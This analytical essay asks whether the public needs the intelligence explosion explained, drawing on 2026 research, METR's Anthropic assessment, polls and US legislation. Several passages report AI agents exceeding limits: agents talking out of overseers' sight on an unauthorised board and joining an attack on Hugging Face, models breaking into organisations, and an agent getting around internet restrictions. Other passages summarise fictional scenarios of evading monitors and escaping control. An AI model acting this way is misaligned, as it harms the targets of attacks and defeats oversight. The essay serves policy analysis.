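The remaining worry is that winning over one party's supporters could turn the other party's supporters against the campaign. Climate change is the usual precedent. In a 2021 study of American news coverage, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republicans' growing scepticism owed much to hearing Democratic politicians speak about the subject, while hearing Republicans deny it seemed to matter less. If they are right, an accurate explanation can push people away when it comes from a politician they oppose, and a famous partisan who takes up the cause may reduce its overall support.

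Opinion on AI has not yet divided in this way. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have both drawn attention to Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, so voters on both sides can hear it from someone they trust. But people who agree about the danger may still disagree about the remedy. Republicans in Roniger's experiment already showed greater worry but less support for regulation. If a party came to associate AI safety with its opponents' regulations, its members might start to doubt the danger too.

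The argument that explaining the Singularity would polarise the public therefore rests mainly on the history of climate policy. Republicans had reasons to resist climate policy no matter who explained it, including the cost to oil and coal companies and the states that depend on them. AI companies could give politicians similar reasons to resist a halt, even if every campaigner stayed politically neutral.

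## Is an intelligence explosion the idea that the public needs explained?

Campaigners could avoid some of these harms by leaving the intelligence explosion out of their message. Warnings that chatbots may hurt children don't lead people to start AI companies, and the people in Engagious' groups supported testing and incident reports whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The intelligence explosion is also one of the harder ideas in the subject to explain. Explaining it to the public is worthwhile only if people would otherwise fail to demand an important rule, or would demand it too late.

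### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers argued that policymakers, including heads of government, urgently need to understand the idea of an intelligence explosion. They included Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy research institute's summary of their paper, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Once an AI system can do their jobs, a company can run many copies of it at once, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would help build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce again. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes one scenario in which a year of progress takes a few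 weeks.

The evidence that this has started comes mainly from two companies. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26%. AI also wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

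These figures show that AI is doing more of the research, but the research may not be going much faster. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, it would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be larger if AI also helped people with the other 74%.

The researchers expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years. They also fear that society could not adapt in time, that AI could escape human control, and that a company or country with a small lead could gain a decisive one. They want governments to:

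1. Find out what is happening, by putting auditors inside the companies and making the companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving and whether AI takes part in important research decisions.
2. Develop ways to steer or stop it, such as a speed limit on capabilities, isolated networks for AI research, the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements with tools to verify them.
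3. Prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans for cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control, and with ways for citizens to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

"Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." Simpler worries about AI cannot supply this reason to act early. Someone who fears for jobs can reasonably wait to see whether unemployment rises, but if the researchers are right, a government that waits for proof of an intelligence explosion may lose the chance to act in the same few months that it gets the proof.

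The public might not see evidence of an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research to themselves. Even progress in publicly available systems can be hard to notice. In Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), Shakeel Hashim points out that the biggest advances of 2025 were in coding agents, which most people never use, while the average ChatGPT user hardly benefited from better models. He worries that people who cannot appreciate the pace of AI development cannot prepare for it. People who learn about AI mainly by using it would therefore need someone to tell them about an intelligence explosion.

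### Would faster research keep getting faster?

Whether Good's feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research and takes six months to double its own research ability. It starts the next doubling with twice the ability, so it will finish in less than six months unless that doubling needs at least twice as much work.

| Work each doubling needs, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in all |
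|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as much | 4.2 months | 2.9 months | About 19 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 3 times as much | 9 months | 13.5 months | About 57 years |

Ten doublings multiply research ability by about 1,000, so two people who both accept Good's reasoning can expect very different futures if they disagree about one number.

The table also leaves out the steps that AI cannot speed up. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work almost instantly, but the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as ever. Research then goes at most ten times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. The September researchers accept that long training runs, limited computing power, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent many of their scenarios. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the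 research group Forethought, partly answers this objection. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the slow steps may get shorter too. The paper concludes that better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster without any added hardware.

People also disagree about whether Good's feedback loop has already started. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see researchers' use of AI as the start of the loop, and others who think it is more like the move from paper to spreadsheets, which made accountants faster but didn't design better spreadsheets. In Field's interviews, academics were more sceptical of an explosion than people who worked at AI companies. Company staff know more about the newest systems, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will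 change the world.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case against sudden change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish invention from adoption, and expect AI to transform the world gradually, as electricity did, because organizations such as hospitals and banks take years to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They want governments to make society more resilient, and think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can use its own inventions the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is better evidence about how soon everyone else would feel the effects, provided the AI stays under control.

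### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's findings at length. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

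METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a rough guess of 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about the obstacles several times. METR also thought the index might exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

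This supports the September paper more than it undermines it, but it does not settle whether each speedup in research will lead to another. A very good tool could double the pace once without accelerating it further. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff described "signs of life". The comparison with spreadsheets will look better if Anthropic is still working at about twice its old pace in late 2027, while Good's argument will look better if the pace has reached four or eight times the old one.

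Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a much smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. After METR's report, many people brought their forecasts forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year. The forecast is therefore disputed as both too early and too late, and a campaigner who tells the public that superintelligence is decades away would also be overclaiming.

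The public can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In Bostrom's terms, Anthropic was treating the details as a data hazard. Its reason may be sound, but anyone explaining an intelligence explosion then has to ask listeners to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Tests of publicly available models can replace only part of that evidence, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

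### What Jack Clark told the IMF

On 17 October, between the September paper and METR's report, Clark lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. His audience of economists, bankers and policymakers was well educated but mostly new to the subject. He joked that he was a human being, that there was only one of him, and that he had taken almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. An AI company can copy a trained model in far less time, so the joke was a good introduction to why automated research might be fast.

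In a talk published in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) told the audience that the Singularity had begun. He quoted Vinge's prediction and connected it to a problem economists already know: for half a century, countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has produced less. He argued that AI could reverse this. He cited AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses designed with AI, drugs now in trials and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

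This skilfully reduced the number of steps his audience had to follow to reach the idea. But most of his examples show AI speeding up other sciences, and the code is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up its own development. METR estimated a doubling in progress at the same company over a different period.

Clark mentioned cyberattacks and said the Singularity would bring "great wealth and potentially great peril", but told the audience he would concentrate on the benefits. In his introduction for newsletter readers, he promised to cover the risks in later issues, but many of the bankers who heard him in Bangkok presumably don't subscribe. Less than three weeks earlier, he had put his name to a paper that lists human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI. He also had a financial interest in how people saw AI, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.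 Clark acknowledged that he was both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it.

Clark's claim that the Singularity had begun is harder to defend than his choice of subject. The Vinge passage he quoted describes what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. According to METR, Anthropic's research was going faster mainly because AI was assisting people. He may turn out to be right, but he presented a disputed interpretation to non-specialists as fact.

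That is a fault even if it leads people to support good rules. They cannot weigh the cost of a rule properly if they do not know how uncertain the danger is. It is also a practical risk, because an uneventful 2027 would make the claim look like one more false alarm. A speaker can be accurate without being long-winded:

AI companies are using AI to build better AI. This has probably made at least one of them about twice as fast. Researchers disagree about whether the gains will keep building on one another. If the gains do, governments may have very little time to react.

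### Which rules depend on the idea

The practical test is whether people who had never heard of an intelligence explosion would have a reason to support the same measures.

| Measure | Reason to support it anyway | What a possible intelligence explosion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Companies have a motive to hide faults in their products | Auditors need to watch research inside the company, before any release |
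| Liability for harm | Victims deserve compensation, and the threat of paying it makes companies more careful | Very little, because courts act after the harm |
| Incident reporting | Regulators can learn from failures | Reports must arrive within days and cover systems that the company has not released |
| Limits on the pace of automated AI research | Almost none | People get time to check each system before it helps to build the next |
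| International halt | Superintelligence might be uncontrollable even if people built it slowly | Countries need to agree before AI can do the research |

The limit on pace is the only proposal that depends on an intelligence explosion being possible. Someone who is sure that AI research will never accelerate itself has no more reason to limit its speed than to limit the speed of battery research. They might still want people to review code written by AI, but to catch mistakes rather than to slow the research.

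A halt does not strictly depend on the idea of an intelligence explosion either. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarises the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, people without a licence might be allowed fewer than ten, and the signatories would enforce these restrictions in other countries, with military strikes if necessary. The treaty would also forbid research that makes training more efficient. Even that clause can be justified more simply, because better methods would let people train a dangerous system with too few chips for inspectors to notice.

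The first three measures can attract support from people who disagree about the forecast. Field found researchers split on whether regulators should set "red lines" that AI must not cross, while almost all favoured transparency. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence about how AI is used and how it fails. But a law requiring an audit before each release, which would satisfy a voter who worries about faulty products, would miss an intelligence explosion among models that a company never releases.

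The officials who draft the law therefore need to understand the idea more than voters do. They could put a limit on automated research into a bill that voters support because of jobs, just as the negotiators at Montreal settled details that few shoppers knew about. But AI companies would fight the most expensive clause, and voters who had never heard of the danger would be unlikely to notice if legislators removed it. California's legislators removed the audits from SB 53, and an audit is much easier to explain than a limit on automated research. This is a fairly good argument for public understanding, though it applies to only one kind of rule and assumes that officials know how to write it.

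### How much of the worst case to tell

A campaigner who wants a halt could explain that superintelligence might kill everyone, or talk about jobs, misuse and concentrated power. Alexander's review is often useful on this choice because he is on the moderate side but admires the book. While deciding on grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of more conventional groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

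The two sides disagree about how likely the danger is, as well as how to describe it. Alexander says moderates see perhaps a 5%, 15% or 30% chance that AI turns against humanity, and he guesses that MIRI's figure is around 95% to 99%. Someone who believes the chance is 15% is being candid when she says so, even if MIRI finds her message timid. The charge of evasion applies to a speaker who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs.

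The advantage of moderate messages is that most people already agree with them. Messages about jobs did best in Seismic's tests, and Alexander wrote in 2025 that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it. They disliked it because it might take their jobs, replace art, help students cheat, enrich billionaires or use too much water. He wondered whether the right book could turn this hostility into support for a ban. But people who oppose AI for different reasons can also stop opposing it, one group at a time, as their concerns are met. A data centre that recycles its water satisfies one group, and a generous retraining scheme might satisfy another.

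Each moderate message supports different rules. Misuse is a good reason to test whether a model helps people make weapons and to guard it against theft, but not to slow down a careful company. Concentrated power, which already worried Hibbard in 2012, is more closely tied to the intelligence explosion, because the September researchers expect an explosion to turn small leads into decisive ones. A speaker could get from the familiar fear of powerful companies to the feedback loop in two or three steps. But the same message might make a listener in Washington more eager to beat China.

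Alexander complains about people who answer the argument for superintelligence by saying the *real* danger is something else, such as tech oligarchs or climate change, as if only one danger could exist. Campaigners who talk only about jobs risk teaching the public the same mistake.

People may also dismiss the worst case. Alexander suspects that when a claim would change everything but isn't obviously true, many people conclude it must be false because changing everything would be inconvenient. He admits to reasoning this way about falling sperm counts and disappearing insects. The habit has some value, because people hear many predictions of disaster and acting on them can do harm. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But the habit also kept countries from preparing for COVID while the virus was still confined to China. If Alexander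 is right, a longer account of how AI could improve itself will not persuade people who reason this way, because they need a reason to treat this warning differently from the others.

He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares made their case less believable by dramatising it. In their story, an AI called Sable learns to think in terms its monitors do not recognise, escapes through a consumer product, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives people cancer. Each twist gives the reader another chance to find the story crazy. Alexander preferred the approach of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which a company gradually hands more work to an AI that has quietly developed the wrong goals.

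He would also have presented the treaty differently. Critics seized on the military strikes. He would have said only that the treaty follows the usual methods of arms control, which would have been accurate and easier to accept. But someone who signed a petition for the treaty and learned about the strikes later might reasonably feel misled, so Yudkowsky and Soares had a good reason to be clear about them.

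Insiders can also deliver a blunt message. Paul Christiano, whose work on logic interested MIRI in 2013, later helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures, speaking only for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that developers should probably slow down now.

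Christiano had three evenings, one each for the evidence, how a takeover might happen and what to do about it. Clark had a single lecture and a different audience, so their choices are not directly comparable. But Christiano's estimate comes with a condition, so a listener who doubts that companies will build AI that recklessly can reject the condition and still understand the warning. Clark's claim that the Singularity has begun leaves a doubtful listener only the option of disagreeing.

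## What did governments and companies do when public fear of AI was high in 2026?

By the time Christiano gave his lectures in November 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they worried about AI. The months from mid-July to early December are the closest thing yet to a test of the public-first view. In that time OpenAI's agents attacked another company, industry insiders warned of extinction, and Americans elected a new Congress. If voters' worry is enough to make governments restrain AI companies, binding rules should have followed, and if governments never act without it, nobody should have been drafting such rules before voters were worried.

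### What Americans told pollsters

The London research firm Public First, which shares its name with an American political group that campaigns for AI safety laws, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline overstates the result, because someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

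Other pollsters asked about the same danger and got very different figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% rated the risk of human extinction as high, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers and 65% for the loss of many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are compatible, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a risk without thinking it high.

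When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Most of the 2,051 adults CBS News polled from 16 to 18 September did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that they wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Turkish newspaper report on the poll, Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, adds that only 45% thought competing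 with China was that important.

Two more surveys asked directly about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, defined it as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, before asking voters about it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) published the firm's results on 28 November in *Building an unpopular world*.

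| Pollster | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for *Politico* | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development, or continue it? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac | Adults nationwide | Which of four options on pace should companies follow? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
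| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Blue Rose Research | Just over 2,000 adults | Would you push a button to stop AI advancing? | 58% yes |

Nearly half of Americans chose a pause when the main alternative was to carry on, but fewer than a third chose to stop when slowing down was also an option. The imaginary button was more popular, at 58%, perhaps because pushing it requires no sacrifice and nobody has to enforce the result. Campaigners who cite that figure as support for a treaty with inspectors and penalties are therefore overstating the evidence.

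Blue Rose also found that 65% of people opposed a world without work and 59% did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo points out that these people were rejecting AI that had gone right by its makers' standards. This is a problem for the research-first view, because a perfect method for making AI do what its developers intend would not satisfy people who object to those intentions.

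### More worried, or worried all along?

Few of these questions have earlier results for comparison. But Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it describes as little changed since its March poll. So the July attack and the warnings that followed seem to have had little effect on people's overall view of AI.

Seven months before the attack, the public's view of AI was already poor, and politicians could find evidence that voters favoured caution. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China.

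Concern about the gravest risks may have grown more than general dislike of AI. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten percentage points after December 2025. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. People may have disliked AI about as much in September as in March, but for a new reason.

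None of the questions reported from these polls tested whether people understood how AI could speed up its own improvement. Bryson Gillette came closest by telling voters that superintelligent AI would outdo humans at research, but it asked only whether they approved and whether humans could control it. 61% thought humans would have little or no control, but a voter could answer both questions without connecting the research with the loss of control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, would count as worried in almost any of these polls. He brought up *The Terminator* himself, but his greatest fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

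### What people were reacting to

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | News appears of a draft AI safety bill by a Democrat and a Republican in the House |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| 23 July | The two House members introduce their bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| First half of September | An Anthropic researcher resigns in protest, and Bernie Sanders proposes banning superintelligence |
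| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls on leading AI companies to slow down together |
| 13–28 September | Public First, CBS News and AP-NORC conduct their polls |
| 25 September | The United States announces AI talks with China |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

The July attack may have contributed to the September fears mainly through the people who had followed it closely, including AI company staff, journalists and legislators. Most people in Engagious' groups that summer had not heard of it. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

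Insiders had the public's attention by September. Landymore recounts that the departing Anthropic researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay followed within days and won the support of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Public First began polling the next day, during heavy news coverage of the subject, so its figures may be unusually high. Only 26% of its respondents thought the AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, but Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. People apparently believed a warning from executives they did not trust, perhaps because it seemed to go against the executives' interests.

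It is hardest to assess how much years of campaigning contributed to public fear. The Observatory's figure had been rising since 2022, so the events of 2026 cannot explain the earlier increase, though ChatGPT and other new products could. Campaigners had also influenced insiders such as Amodei, who heard MIRI's arguments in 2013. Journalists who had to explain the July attack could draw on two decades of writing about machines that escape control.

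The order of events rules out some explanations. The warnings in September did not cause the worry that Fox News had already measured in December, and the September polls did not cause OpenAI's pause in August. But the order doesn't show how much each of the causes that came before the polls contributed. To find that out, somebody would have needed to ask the same people the same questions every month and record what each had heard.

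### What the companies did

OpenAI first paused training that prepares models for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In late September, OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

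These were sacrifices for companies in a race, and no law required them. Technical findings seem to have prompted them more than public opinion did, since the companies acted after their own models misbehaved and the first pauses came before the September polls. That somewhat supports the research-first view, because a company can respond to a failed test only if somebody has designed the test. But the companies knew that a second attack like July's would bring lawsuits and congressional hearings, so the prospect of public anger may have influenced them before pollsters measured it.

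A weakness of voluntary pauses is that each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and one company's pause did not bind the others. Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed a slower pace but did not agree on a common moratorium, as the biologists had before Asilomar. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace covers the weeks before and after Amodei's essay.

Public feeling had a clearer effect on the industry's political spending. Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation, had promised to spend heavily on the midterm elections. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million gift to the network after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge,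 2026) describes AI funding groups changing tactics just before the election because of a backlash in both parties.

### What Washington did

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence:

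1. It can accelerate AI research and development.
2. It can get into secured systems without permission.
3. It can keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

The first criterion puts part of Good's argument into a bill, but it is very broad. If meeting it alone were enough, the ban would probably cover models already in use at Anthropic, since METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. If a system had to meet all three criteria, the ban would not cover a model that completely automated a company's research but shut down when told to.

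President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage, and he called warnings about AI a "hoax". At the end of September he met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House, where they signed what he described as a constitution for policing themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of Americans supported roughly this kind of oversight, but as a requirement that companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

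In their talks, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, which Washington named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called an AI dialogue. The incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but the talks also set no binding limit on what companies may build.

Trump's accord used the term "super intelligence" too, and in October he appointed the head of a "Super Intelligence Force", although he dismissed the danger. How often politicians mention superintelligence is therefore a poor measure of whether outreach has worked.

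### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and AI featured in many of their campaigns. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both campaigned against data centres, the large buildings that house AI chips, and defeated Republican incumbents. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

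That figure suggests that AI had become much more salient since hardly anyone named it as the country's most important problem. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose partly because of their effect on the environment and local resources, and voters could call any number of issues major factors. When CNN asked for a single top concern, 39% of voters said the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, followed by health care, foreign policy and crime. The percentages in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) add up to 100, so CNN probably did not offer AI as an answer, and its poll can't show how many people would have chosen it.

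CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For these voters, the issue did not outweigh party loyalty. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue in mid-September. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% Republicans and 39% neither. With prices high and Trump's approval at 38% in CNN's exit poll, Democrats would probably have done well even without AI as an issue.

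The two AI funding networks are also hard to judge by their results. Public First, the American group, spent more than $63 million in support of stricter regulation, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. Its most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Some candidates Leading the Future supported have since backed regulation. Byron Donalds, whom it helped to become governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

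### Was public concern enough for binding rules?

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead for that reason. The new Congress meets in January, but its Democratic majorities will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

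Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which will help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

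Congress's failure to legislate by December does not show that public pressure never works, because less than five months is a short time for Congress, and the governments at Montreal took much longer to act on the ozone hole. The delay is a more serious problem for someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because a law that takes two years will come too late if AI companies can automate most of their research during 2027.

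Voters got binding rules much faster where they could pass them directly. On election day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, and that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. Like the 1963 test ban, the measures deal with the part of the problem that people can see near their homes. They may slow AI development slightly by making computing power more expensive, but a company can still automate its research in a city that allows its data centre.

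### Was public concern needed?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of the FRONTIER Act by 4 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt the draft. The bill would require developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations to report incidents, assess the safety of their models and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is stronger than any in the state laws of 2025.

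The June draft shows that legislators did not need the alarm of September to act. It does not prove that they would have acted if voters had not been worried, because the Fox News poll shows that the public was already worried in June. Legislators also had a reason to act that many worried voters might have disliked. The draft would have stopped states from making certain AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and technology companies had wanted a single national standard for years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

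A second example came after the election, on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted AI chips through data centres abroad. A spy scandal involving the head of the chip company Nvidia had increased the pressure for tighter controls. The rule is binding and deals with the computing power that an intelligence explosion would need, but it came from fear of China, which fewer than half of Americans ranked as a high priority for AI policy. It also restrains foreign developers, who do not vote or lobby in Washington as easily as American ones.

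The government has not yet severely restrained powerful American companies, with or without pressure from voters, so neither example shows whether it would do so without that pressure. The rewriting of the FRONTIER Act suggests that pressure helps. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a new outline that would let states keep any AI laws stricter than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The election gave her party the House majority that makes this possible, but she would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

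Trahan's new version would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, and submit to audits of it. Other Democrats have gone further. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban the process, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards exist. Politicians proposed these rules about an intelligence explosion even though no poll had shown that voters understood the idea. The politicians could have learned of it from researchers, company staff or one another.

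Such a clause is easier to propose than to keep in a bill, as the loss of SB 53's audits shows. If Trahan's audits of recursive self-improvement become law while voters are still thinking mainly about jobs and data centres, it will be much harder to argue that the public must understand the intelligence explosion first. Public-first advocates will have their best evidence so far if legislators instead remove that clause and keep the popular ones.
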